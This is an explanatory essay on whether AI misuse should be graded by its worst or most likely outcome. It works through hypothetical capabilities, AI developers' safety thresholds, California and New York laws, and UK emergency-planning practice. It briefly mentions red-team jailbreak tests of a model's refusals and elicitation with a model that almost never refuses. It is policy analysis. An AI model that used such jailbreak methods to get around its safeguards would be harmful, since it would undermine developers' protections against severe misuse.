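# Maximum credible harm or most likely harm as the measure of AI misuse severity

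## What does it mean to grade misuse by its worst or its most likely outcome?

Misuse of an AI system is the deliberate use of it to cause harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or helping to make a weapon. The companies that build the most capable systems assess this danger before release, and laws in California and the European Union increasingly require them to. Part of the assessment is judging severity, or how much harm the misuse would cause. The same capability can lead to very different results. Many people who try to do serious damage with an AI system's help will fail, some will cause minor trouble, and a very few might cause a disaster. To give a single grade, an assessor has to choose one of these results or an average of them, and the choice can change the grade a thousandfold.

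*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misuse as a user deliberately instructing the system to do something harmful, against the developer's wishes. This excludes accidents and cases where the AI system acts against the developer's intent without a malicious user. Assessors usually begin with a threat model, a description of who would misuse the system, roughly how, against whom and with what harm. Developers use the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards, and design tests to find out whether a model has reached it. Much of the testing concerns uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, that comes from using the AI system.

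*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of likelihood and severity. It notes that a severity scale can count deaths, injuries or money, or can list harmful events such as a successful cyberattack. Some scales use only numbered levels. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and defined each level across several kinds of harm. An assessor using such a scale still has to choose a reference outcome, which is the one outcome, out of the many a capability could lead to, that the assessor places on the scale.

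### Two capabilities, several grades

Two hypothetical capabilities make the options easier to compare. The unit of harm could be a death or a million dollars without changing the arithmetic. In both cases, none of the harm would happen without the AI system, so all of it counts as uplift.

Attackers make 1,000 attempts a year with capability A. On average 900 of these fail and do no harm, 90 cause 1 unit of harm, 9 cause 100 units and 1 causes 10,000. Attackers also make 1,000 attempts a year with capability B, of which 600 succeed, each causing 30 units.

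The maximum credible harm is the largest harm a capability could enable, excluding outcomes the assessor considers too unlikely to count. For B it is 30. For A it is 10,000, provided the assessor accepts as credible a result with a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring in a single attempt. Over a year of 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that it occurs at least once is about 63 percent, so an assessor might dismiss the result when considering one attempt but plan for it when considering a whole year.

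British emergency planners use a similar measure, the reasonable worst-case scenario. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) defines it as the worst plausible version of a risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". If planners excluded levels of damage reached in fewer than one attempt in 200, the reasonable worst case for A would be 100 units, because about one attempt in 100 does at least that much damage and only one in 1,000 does more. No formula separates this term from maximum credible harm. Both mean the worst outcome left after excluding those judged too unlikely, so both depend on where that threshold is set.

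The most likely harm is the harm that occurs most often. For A it is 0 over all attempts and 1 over successful attempts, so anyone who quotes it has to state which. For B it is 30 either way. The typical outcome is the median, which is the harm done by the middle attempt when all 1,000 are ranked by harm. It is 0 for A and 30 for B, the same as the most likely harm over all attempts, but the two measures can differ. If 400 attempts failed and the other 600 each did a different amount of damage, the most likely harm would be 0 and the median would be above 0.

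Expected harm is the average over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For A, the yearly total is 90 × 1 + 9 × 100 + 1 × 10,000 = 10,990 units, or 10.99 per attempt and 109.9 per success. For B, the total is 600 × 30 = 18,000 units, or 18 per attempt and 30 per success. No single attempt with A causes close to 10.99 units of harm, and one attempt in the thousand causes 91 percent of the total. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare, very large events account for much of the harm, as they do here.

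| Reference outcome | Capability A | Capability B | Graded worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum credible harm | 10,000 | 30 | A |
| Reasonable worst case, cut at 1 attempt in 200 | 100 | 30 | A |
| Most likely harm, all attempts | 0 | 30 | B |
| Most likely harm, successes only | 1 | 30 | B |
| Typical outcome | 0 | 30 | B |
| Expected harm per attempt | 10.99 | 18 | B |
| Expected harm per success | 109.9 | 30 | A |

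An assessor who grades by maximum harm ranks A first, while one who grades by the typical outcome or by expected harm per attempt ranks B first. As the last row shows, A does more harm on average than B among successful attempts, and falls behind only when failed attempts are counted. Expected harm per attempt includes likelihood, so strictly speaking it measures risk rather than severity. An assessor who wants to keep the two separate, as Koessler and colleagues do, would use the average harm per successful attempt and report the chance of success next to it.

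All the figures per attempt also depend on what counts as an attempt. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) counts only cases in which a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Suppose a rule like this removed 850 half-hearted failures from A's record and none from B's. A would have 150 attempts left, including 50 failures. Its typical outcome would rise from 0 to 1, and its expected harm per attempt would rise from 10.99 to about 73, well above B's 18. The yearly totals (10,990 and 18,000) and the maximums would not change.

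### An old problem in safety engineering

Safety engineers have the same difficulty with the risk matrix, a common tool that sets out likelihood and severity on a grid. Each hazard goes into one cell, so they have to choose a single severity for it. In its guidance on *Safety Risk Matrices*, the UK Ministry of Defence gives the example of a fire, which can cause anything from no harm to several deaths, and acknowledges that it can be hard to choose which pair of likelihood and consequence to enter.

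Standards Malaysia's *MS IEC/ISO 31010:2011* (2011), the Malaysian edition of a 2009 international standard that has since been revised, allows assessors to rank the most common outcome, the most serious one, or some combination. It favours the most serious credible outcome "in many cases", because that outcome poses the largest threat and is often what people worry about most. It also allows assessors to enter the common problem and the unlikely catastrophe as two separate risks. That is a sensible approach for something like capability A, but the Ministry of Defence warns of "accident splitting", in which an analyst divides one safety issue into several accidents and each then looks less risky than the whole.

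The Malaysian standard also requires assessors to use the probability of the chosen outcome, not of the event as a whole, and this rule is easy to break. One attempt in ten with A succeeds, but only one success in a hundred causes the worst result, 10,000 units. An assessor who multiplies 10,000 by the one-in-ten chance of success gets 1,000 units per attempt, about 90 times the correct 10.99.

Comparing risks also requires using the same kind of reference outcome for each one. A government document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) gives a reason for requesting a reasonable worst case for every national risk, which is that officials might otherwise compare the best case of some risks with the worst case of others. For example, an assessor who used A's typical outcome and B's maximum would be comparing 0 with 30, and might conclude that A was harmless.

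### Three meanings of "worst case"

In writing on AI misuse, "worst case" can mean the most able attacker, the model at its full ability, or the most harmful result. Only the last is a reference outcome, since the other two are assumptions about how an attack happens.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI apply "worst case" to both the attacker and the model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, they trained it further to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. On their own tests, the strengthened model scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had already judged to fall short of its threshold for strong safeguards. The scores give a rough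 upper limit on what a capable attacker could have got from the model at the time, but they don't measure how many people a resulting attack would harm.

An assessment can also combine worst-case assumptions about the model and the outcome with a fairly modest assumption about the attacker. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers try to approximate the full capability that the adversary in the threat model could extract, using the strongest settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Yet the adversary in one of the company's main biological threat models is a "novice" with a basic technical background. The outcome of concern is severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

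Clymer and colleagues combine the assumptions differently. They sketch an argument that a developer could use to show that its safeguards work. They are cautious about the attacker, since the people who test the safeguards are more competent on average than the novices they stand in for. But they measure harm by the expected damage per successful attempt, which is an average. A reader told only that the assessment was "conservative" could easily mistake the damage figure for an upper limit.

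Capability A shows that assuming more skilled attackers does little to make a grade based on the typical outcome reflect rare, severe harm. If A's ordinary attackers are replaced by abler ones who succeed six times in ten, the same rate as with B, and the mix of harm among successes stays the same, expected harm per attempt rises from 10.99 to about 66, and A overtakes B on that measure. The maximum stays at 10,000, and the typical outcome rises only from 0 to 1, so an assessor who grades by the typical outcome still ranks B as more severe.

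### What depends on the choice

The reference outcome helps determine which capabilities get safeguards. Suppose a developer commits to strong safeguards for any capability whose maximum credible harm exceeds 1,000 units. Of the two, only A qualifies. If the trigger is instead an expected harm of 15 units per attempt, only B qualifies, and the developer releases A with no special protection.

Real thresholds diverge in a similar way, though less neatly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how AI companies word their thresholds for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold applies when a model gives enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's applies when a model has certain abilities, such as automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The paper concludes that the same capability can meet OpenAI's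 threshold without yet meeting Google DeepMind's. A threshold worded as an ability doesn't state a reference outcome, but somebody chose one earlier when deciding which abilities were dangerous enough to list.

The definition of severe harm can determine in advance which capability is graded as more severe. Shah and colleagues describe severe harm as "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leave the exact threshold to society, but they exclude any harm that happens regularly. The harm from capability B occurs 600 times a year, so under that exclusion it could never count as severe, although it adds up to more than the harm from A. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects to similar vagueness in a related Google DeepMind safety argument. The reviewers would expect such an argument to name specific patient outcomes in medicine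 and to use a scale of injuries in the car industry.

The choice also changes what a test has to show. To estimate the typical outcome, testers need participants who resemble real attackers, but a fairly small trial is enough. A simulated trial of 100 attempts with capability A would produce around 90 failures, enough to show that the median is 0. The same trial would be nearly useless for estimating the maximum. It has a 90 percent chance of containing no 10,000-unit result, and in that case its average would very probably be below 3 units per attempt, when the true figure is 10.99. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the worst result at least once.

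Nobody is likely to run 3,000 realistic attempts, so developers who care about the worst outcome tend to ask whether they can rule it out. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not exclude that they had reached it, even without direct evidence that they had. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations that are too conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no good reason.

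## Which outcome do AI developers and laws grade against?

Neither the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic nor the two American state laws on the subject require assessors to grade a capability by its worst or its typical outcome. Most of these texts start from a very large harm, such as thousands of deaths, and leave the assessor to decide whether a model makes harm on that scale possible or more likely. Outcomes below that scale don't count, and how far an outcome might exceed it often makes no difference to the grade.

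The companies revise these texts often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed the last, version 3.4, as current on 2 December. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from April 2026. OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It promised a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, but was still applying the 2025 thresholds in September. OpenAI (2026) also introduced a Frontier Governance Framework in May, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

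### How large the harm has to be

OpenAI's framework sets its minimum at severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost. The framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, and OpenAI associates the biological version of Critical with weapons that could cause millions of deaths.

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. The threshold for known weapons covers systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic does not quantify "catastrophic". It uses the word in its ordinary sense and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples.

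The second threshold covers systems that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. Here Anthropic does set a minimum scale of harm, since the weapon must have the potential to cause an event at least comparable to COVID-19. Governments have reported about 7 million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization. The threshold changed recently, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the update.

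Google DeepMind's framework also depends on "severe harm", for which Shah and colleagues set no exact threshold.

The legal threshold is much lower. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026 and defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. OpenAI's summary mentions 50 "fatalities" and omits serious injuries, which makes the threshold sound harder to meet than it is.

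New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a harm threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That version would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced these provisions with ones close to California's, including the 50-person threshold. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

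If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times California's in casualties and 200 times in money. The reported death toll of COVID-19 is about 140,000 times California's casualty threshold. California's dollar threshold covers damage to property, while OpenAI's covers economic damage of any kind, so the trade lost when a cyberattack closes a port clearly counts toward OpenAI's threshold but may not count toward California's.

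Companies handle the gap by keeping separate definitions. Anthropic covers SB 53 in separate compliance documents to keep its main policy focused on larger catastrophes. OpenAI notes that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

### What "plausible", "foreseeable" and "expected" require

The likelihood words matter as much as the size of the harm, because a floor alone would let in any disaster that somebody could imagine. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if the risk meets five criteria:

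- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible threat model in the area would lead to severe harm.
- **Net new:** attackers could not achieve the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021.
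- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent or repair it.

"Plausible" here means that someone can explain how the harm would happen. None of the criteria sets a minimum probability, so an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance could pass if the path to it were clear enough. OpenAI considers probability later, when it evaluates how likely severe harm is from a deployed model with safeguards in place. It says it doesn't rely on the historical record alone because new kinds of risk may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened, which an assessor could not grade from the typical results of past attacks.

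California's test, "foreseeable and material", is probably stricter, though neither word has a numerical threshold. Lawyers usually call a harm foreseeable if a reasonable person could have anticipated it, so a harm can be foreseeable without being likely. "Material" excludes risks too small to matter to a decision. Together the words seem to rule out far-fetched disasters but include rare ones that an informed developer could anticipate. The European Union's AI Act uses a similar phrase, "reasonably foreseeable", in its definition of systemic risk, but gives no casualty figure.

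Whether an outcome is too rare to count depends partly on the period considered. If each unit of harm from the hypothetical capability A is a death, the chance that A exceeds California's 50-person figure is 1 percent in any one attempt but close to certain over a year.

Google DeepMind comes closest to grading by an average. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation that covers models whose ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour could reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Its threshold for cyberattacks has similar wording. The phrase can be read in two ways, which can lead to opposite grades.

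"At severe scale" could describe either the total extra expected harm or a single event. Suppose "severe" means 1,000 deaths. On the first reading, both A and B qualify, because over a year A adds 10,990 expected deaths and B adds 18,000. Neither would qualify if the company calculated expected harm per attempt. On the second reading, only events that are severe in themselves count towards the expected harm. A then adds 10,000 expected deaths a year from its one enormous attack, and B adds none, because each of its attacks kills only 30 people. The second reading fits better with the framework's stated concern with severe harm.

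Anthropic refers to the "potential" of a weapon, which sets no minimum probability for the disaster itself. It considers likelihood when describing what safeguards should achieve. For known weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing the model. The severity is therefore fixed in advance, and developers have to argue about the change in probability. Anthropic does use an average for a different danger, a model acting against its developer's wishes. Two of the main claims in its August report are that the expected harm from particular kinds of misalignment is low.

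### Abilities in place of outcomes

These texts define harm by its results, but most of the thresholds that trigger safeguards are based on what a model can do. This difference mattered in practice in 2026, when OpenAI decided that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given a general instruction.

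OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) bases the decision on test results and expert assessments. Astra scored 100 percent on one public benchmark, and in expert-led tests it turned previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system into working attacks. The announcement contains no estimate of how many people such attacks might hurt or how much money they might cost. OpenAI had in effect judged how severe the harm could be earlier, when it wrote the threshold and associated it with "catastrophe from unilateral actors, hacking military or industrial systems".

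OpenAI based its decision to release Astra on the likelihood of harm. It concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", citing among other evidence that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards changed OpenAI's view of how probable the harm was, but the company kept the model's capability grade at Critical.

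Grading abilities makes testing easier, but a threshold can then stay the same when the harm used to justify it changes. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms starting at thousands of deaths, while its governance framework starts at about 50, close to California's level. Yet the governance framework's upper tiers for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, so stronger safeguards begin at the same abilities.

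This may be harmless for biological weapons, since a model that could help a novice make one would probably meet both thresholds. It is more worrying for cyberattacks. A model might help someone destroy $1 billion of property even if it can't automate a whole operation against a well-defended target or find useful new flaws by itself. A threshold based on those abilities would miss that model.

SB 53 defines the catastrophic outcome but lets each large developer decide which capabilities could lead to it. These developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk".

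Developers also try to measure the most a model can do, using methods that draw out abilities it might not show in ordinary use. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of this testing as a lower bound on what users might later achieve. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, finds commitments to this kind of testing in seven companies' policies. Developers are being cautious here about what the model can do, not about how much harm would result.

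| Text | Harm named | Likelihood wording | What the threshold grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Plausible" | Capability |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident | "Foreseeable and material" | Capability, in tiers |
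| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Severe harm | "Foreseeable" paths; "expected" harm in some thresholds | Capability, sometimes tied to an outcome |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Catastrophic damage | "Serious potential" | Capability |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | "Potential" | Capability |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" | Outcome; developers choose the capabilities |
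| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | "Foreseeable and material" | Same as California |

### One incident or many

California's single-incident condition strongly affects which capabilities count. Suppose again that each unit of harm is one death. Capability B leads to 600 successful attacks a year that kill 30 people each, or 18,000 in total, and never meets the condition. Capability A leads to fewer deaths, 10,990 a year, but meets the condition because a few of its attacks kill 100 or more people.

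The definition therefore depends on the chance that one incident exceeds a fixed size, rather than on the maximum, typical or average harm. The result is the same whether the worst attack would kill 100 people or 10 million, as long as the chance of more than 50 deaths is the same. An assessor would need another measure to tell which of two qualifying capabilities was more dangerous.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no such condition. The dangers OpenAI associates with its High biological threshold include an increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks, and its cybersecurity concerns include a growing volume of existing attacks. Under that approach, OpenAI could count B's 600 attacks together as severe harm, though its definition doesn't require it to.

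The result changes if the unit is money instead of deaths. If each unit is worth $1 million, A's worst attack costs $10 billion. That is ten times California's trigger, so A would count under the law. But the attack is well short of OpenAI's floor of hundreds of billions, and A would fall below that floor even after adding up a whole year's losses.

California's definition of catastrophic risk also doesn't make clear what counts as one incident. A criminal group might use the same AI-built tool against hundreds of companies in a week, with modest losses at each and more than $1 billion in total. Whether that is one incident or hundreds could decide whether the law applies to cyberattacks.

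The statute further limits its scope to certain kinds of model behaviour. One is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Another is a cyberattack that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal directs closely from start to finish may fall outside that category. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model.

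### Why smaller harms fall outside

The companies mostly explain such high floors as a matter of priorities. OpenAI chose a high bar so that the most severe risks would "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude", and says its safety measures also address many lesser harms. Google DeepMind describes its thresholds as a way to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and handles other concerns through its usage rules and research on AI's effects on society.

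These are reasonable grounds for a special process for catastrophes, but the harms left out aren't necessarily smaller in total, as with B's 18,000 deaths a year. It therefore matters a lot whether a company's ordinary rules treat frequent, medium-sized harms as seriously as its framework treats rare, enormous ones.

The companies also consider how hard a harm would be to cause and to study, and this can count for more than how bad its worst outcome would be. If they ranked dangers by worst outcome alone, nuclear weapons would be near the top of every list. OpenAI places nuclear and radiological capabilities in a lower category for further research. Its governance framework cites the physical barriers to building a nuclear weapon, including access to fissile material, and the difficulty of studying the subject outside classified settings.

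Likelihood also influences which routes to disaster the companies examine. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by analysing "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. Anthropic plans to protect against "the most likely vectors" for novel weapons, and its threshold assumes a realistic team, such as one with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs. Both companies choose outcomes by severity but focus on the likely routes to them, so they could overlook an improbable attack that would do more damage than any they examine.

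Companies largely decide for themselves which routes to harm are foreseeable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, welcomes several changes but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The criticism matters for severity grades because two careful assessors could agree on how many deaths count as severe but disagree about whether a particular route to those deaths is foreseeable.

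## How do emergency planners choose a reasonable worst case?

Like AI developers, the British government has to decide which disasters are credible enough to plan for, in its case across dozens of national emergencies, from heatwaves to terrorist attacks. Its procedure is unusually well documented because a parliamentary committee, an engineering academy and a public inquiry have all examined it. The government published the latest results in July in its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The register contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK Government's guide.

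### From a list of dangers to a score

Each risk has an owner, usually the department that would have to deal with it. The environment department, for example, identifies environmental risks and puts them forward. Under an older UK government methodology, a risk generally qualifies for inclusion only if evidence shows at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will occur in the next year. For an attack, officials can instead rely on credible evidence that somebody has the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country is vulnerable to it.

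This rule uses probability per year rather than per attempt, so it includes more scenarios than it might seem to. The worst result of the hypothetical capability A has a 63 percent chance of occurring in a year, which is tens of thousands of times the British threshold.

Officials may exclude a risk even if it passes the probability test. They leave out events too small to concern central government. They also leave out events whose consequences closely resemble those of a likelier risk, because they want a representative set of emergencies to plan for rather than a complete list. If there is too little evidence to assess a risk, they set it aside for later review. This is understandable, but it makes new dangers more likely to be left out.

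The department then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. Under the older methodology, the scenario had to be "challenging yet plausible" and based on intelligence reports, data or historical precedent. Officials consult their chief scientific adviser, the intelligence agencies and the companies that run important infrastructure. Expert panels challenge the draft. For the 2026 register, these panels included people from industry, charities, universities and local bodies, partly to guard against groupthink.

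Officials score the scenario only after everyone has agreed on it. They estimate its impact in seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and essential services, and combine these into a single score from 1 to 5. They then estimate the likelihood of the same scenario. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 register defines likelihood as the chance that the reasonable worst-case scenario will occur at least once in the assessment period. The government's chief scientific adviser, senior security officials and ministers review and sign off the completed assessments.

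This pairing of impact and likelihood, which the Malaysian standard also requires, is the most important part of the method for grading AI misuse. In the 2026 register, a pandemic has a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent over five years. Both ratings are for a scenario in which up to half the population falls ill. The likelihood of any new outbreak of disease, regardless of scale, is much higher.

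Pairing a scenario with a likelihood is difficult. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which grew out of a review that the Cabinet Office commissioned in 2021, points out that a detailed scenario may be almost certain not to happen in exactly that form. The 2026 scenario for river flooding, for instance, is a two-week flood in a large urban area. The chance of a flood lasting exactly two weeks is tiny. The likelihood is useful only if it covers any flood about as bad as the scenario or worse, and the published definition doesn't say this explicitly.

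The top level of the impact scale also has no upper limit. In the 2020 register, whose scale the Royal Academy of Engineering reproduces, that level started at roughly 1,000 deaths in the UK or £10 billion in economic losses. An industrial accident that killed 1,100 people and a pandemic that killed several hundred thousand could therefore get the same score for deaths. The AI thresholds that start at a fixed number of casualties have the same limitation.

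### Two years for attacks, five for everything else

The UK government now estimates the likelihood of attacks over two years, and of accidents and natural hazards over five. In its 2019 assessment, it used one year for both. It says it uses a shorter period for attacks because malicious threats can change much more quickly. Decades of flood records can help predict the next five years, but a criminal group can form, acquire a new tool or break up within months, so a five-year estimate of its actions would be close to guesswork.

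The Cabinet Office plots both kinds of risk on one chart so that readers can compare them, but risks with the same likelihood score can have different annual chances. An attack with a 5 percent chance over two years has about a 2.5 percent chance a year, while a flood with a 5 percent chance over five years has about a 1 percent chance a year. The attack is therefore about two and a half times as likely in a given year.

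For attacks, officials assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability, then combine the three judgements into one percentage likelihood. The Royal Academy of Engineering found that confidence in these estimates was limited because the threats change quickly. In the 2023 edition of the public register, the Cabinet Office grouped many of the most sensitive risks by theme and plotted each group at the average of its members' scores, so a single point on the chart could represent several different worst cases.

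An AI system that helped attackers would mainly affect the judgement about their capability. The UK Government notes in its 2026 guide that AI can automate cyberattacks and make them easier for newcomers to launch. Under the British method, this help raises the likelihood of the existing scenario but not its impact. If AI also made a more damaging attack possible, the impact score would stay the same until the department rewrote the scenario. AI developers who borrow the method would need to check for both effects, since a model could make familiar attacks more common without increasing the damage the worst ones cause.

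### Somewhere between the worst and the most likely

None of these steps determines how bad the scenario should be. The entry rule sets a minimum probability, but many versions of a flood or a cyberattack would meet it, from fairly ordinary to ruinous. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, describes the reasonable worst case as a "subjective judgement" that falls somewhere between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one. This description comes from evidence given by Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser.

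Reasonable worst cases vary a good deal in how extreme they are. Xinhua's *Pandemic respiratory infections remain greatest threat to UK health security* (2026) describes two from a set published in June 2026 by UKHSA, the UK government's health security agency. In one, a new strain of influenza spreads in several waves and causes symptoms in more than half the population. In the other, a run of warm summers allows a species of mosquito to settle in London and south coast ports, which could lead to the first cases of dengue caught in the UK. Both may be sensible choices, but the flu scenario is a national catastrophe and the dengue scenario could involve a handful of patients. A reader who knows only that both are "reasonable worst cases" can't tell how extreme a scenario each group of experts chose.

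An actual event can be worse than the reasonable worst case. For its pandemic scenario, the UK Government assumes that 50 percent of people fall ill, but it acknowledges that the share could be higher. The scenario is the level officials have decided to prepare for, based partly on what preparation costs and how much risk the country will tolerate.

The department that chooses the scenario also has to prepare for it. A milder scenario would make its plans cheaper and easier to carry out, while a frightening one might help it win money from the Treasury. AI companies have a similar conflict when they decide which threat models count. The British system has more checks than they do, including outside experts and a central team in the Cabinet Office that acts as a referee. But in 2021 that team could not formally audit departments' plans, and the Lords committee thought the whole process far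 too secretive for outsiders to challenge properly. The committee also found a bias against unlikely but very damaging risks, and warned that scores for likelihood and impact could create false confidence.

The method also works better for single events than for steady losses. Under the older methodology, departments had to describe a continuing problem, such as human trafficking, as an increase over a set period. The government dropped this approach in its 2022 assessment and now analyses such "chronic" risks separately. Serious and organised crime left the public register as a result, although the Cabinet Office puts its cost at £37 billion a year or more, over three times the threshold for the top level of the 2020 scale. Capability B would also be awkward to place in the register because its attacks are frequent and moderate.

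### Swine flu in 2009

When a new strain of influenza reached the UK from Mexico in spring 2009, the government had a plan. *The 2009 influenza pandemic* (Hine, 2010), an independent review of the response, sets out the plan's assumptions. In the reasonable worst case, half the population would fall ill and 2.5 percent of those people would die, or 750,000 people in a population of 60 million.

The early information from Mexico was limited and alarming, so it was reasonable to prepare for a severe pandemic in April. In July the government published a much lower worst case of 65,000 deaths. The UK eventually recorded 457 deaths. The original planning figure was more than 1,600 times that number, and the revised figure was about 140 times.

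Either figure could still have been reasonable, because a worst case should usually turn out to be too high, and one mild pandemic is little evidence of whether a severe one had a 1 percent or a 10 percent chance. The stronger criticism is about how officials used the plan. Several people told Hine that they had found it difficult to switch from a plan built around a worse pandemic to a more proportionate response. In the containment phase, staff tested suspected cases in laboratories, traced their contacts and gave out preventive medicine. Some contributors thought these measures had lasted longer than was useful, and some experts argued that they had become impractical as cases multiplied.

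Hine also heard that containment had maintained public confidence at a worrying time and may have slowed the early spread of the virus. The plan was probably better suited to the first weeks, when a catastrophe was still possible, than to the months after it had become unlikely. An AI developer could end up in the same position if it imposed strong safeguards based on a worst-case assumption and had no agreed way to relax them when evidence of lower risk arrived.

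Hine's review also shows that planners use a worst case both to describe how bad a risk could be and to determine how much capacity local services need, and that these two uses can conflict. She thought it would be unsatisfactory for the national plan to imply that responders could cope with many thousands more deaths than they were equipped to handle. She recommended that ministers decide how many deaths to plan for and then make sure that the arrangements existed. She didn't propose a figure, but she also recommended that the chief scientific adviser set up a group to review how officials calculated planning scenarios.

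Readers can also easily mistake a published worst case for a forecast. A headline figure of 65,000 deaths sounds like the expected toll, whatever the accompanying text says. UKHSA now states that its scenarios are not predictions of what is most likely to happen, and the Lords committee makes the same point about the national assessment. Such warnings may help careful readers, but they would probably help more if officials also published the outcome they consider most likely, so that the public could compare it with the worst case.

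### Covid-19 and the gap between two scenarios

The classified assessment of 2019 had two entries that might have applied to Covid-19, with worst cases of 820,000 deaths for pandemic influenza and 200 for any other emerging infectious disease. The rates used in 2009 give the same influenza figure when applied to a population of 65.6 million, about the size of the UK's in 2016, so officials appear to have kept the same basic scenario for a decade and updated the population.

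Covid-19 has killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, over 1,000 times the worst case for an emerging disease and roughly a quarter of the worst case for influenza. The public had seen an even lower figure in the government's 2017 register, which projected 100 deaths, according to the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning.

The government's definition calls for the worst plausible version of a risk, and a new respiratory virus that spread as easily as influenza was plausible. Officials had in effect considered that possibility only for influenza, and this division of diseases into categories changed the worst case by a factor of about 4,000, far more than any dispute over infection rates was likely to. The low figure would have looked reasonable to anyone who relied on recent experience, because SARS, a related coronavirus that spread to more than two dozen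 countries in 2003, killed nobody in Britain.

Choosing a worst case does not guarantee caution. The 200-death scenario was called a worst case, yet it was lower than a sensible average would have been. If officials had given an emerging disease even a 1 percent chance of killing 200,000 people, that alone would have added 2,000 deaths to the expected harm. An AI developer could make the same error by assigning the gravest outcomes to one threat model, such as biological weapons, and assuming that all other threats are limited in scale.

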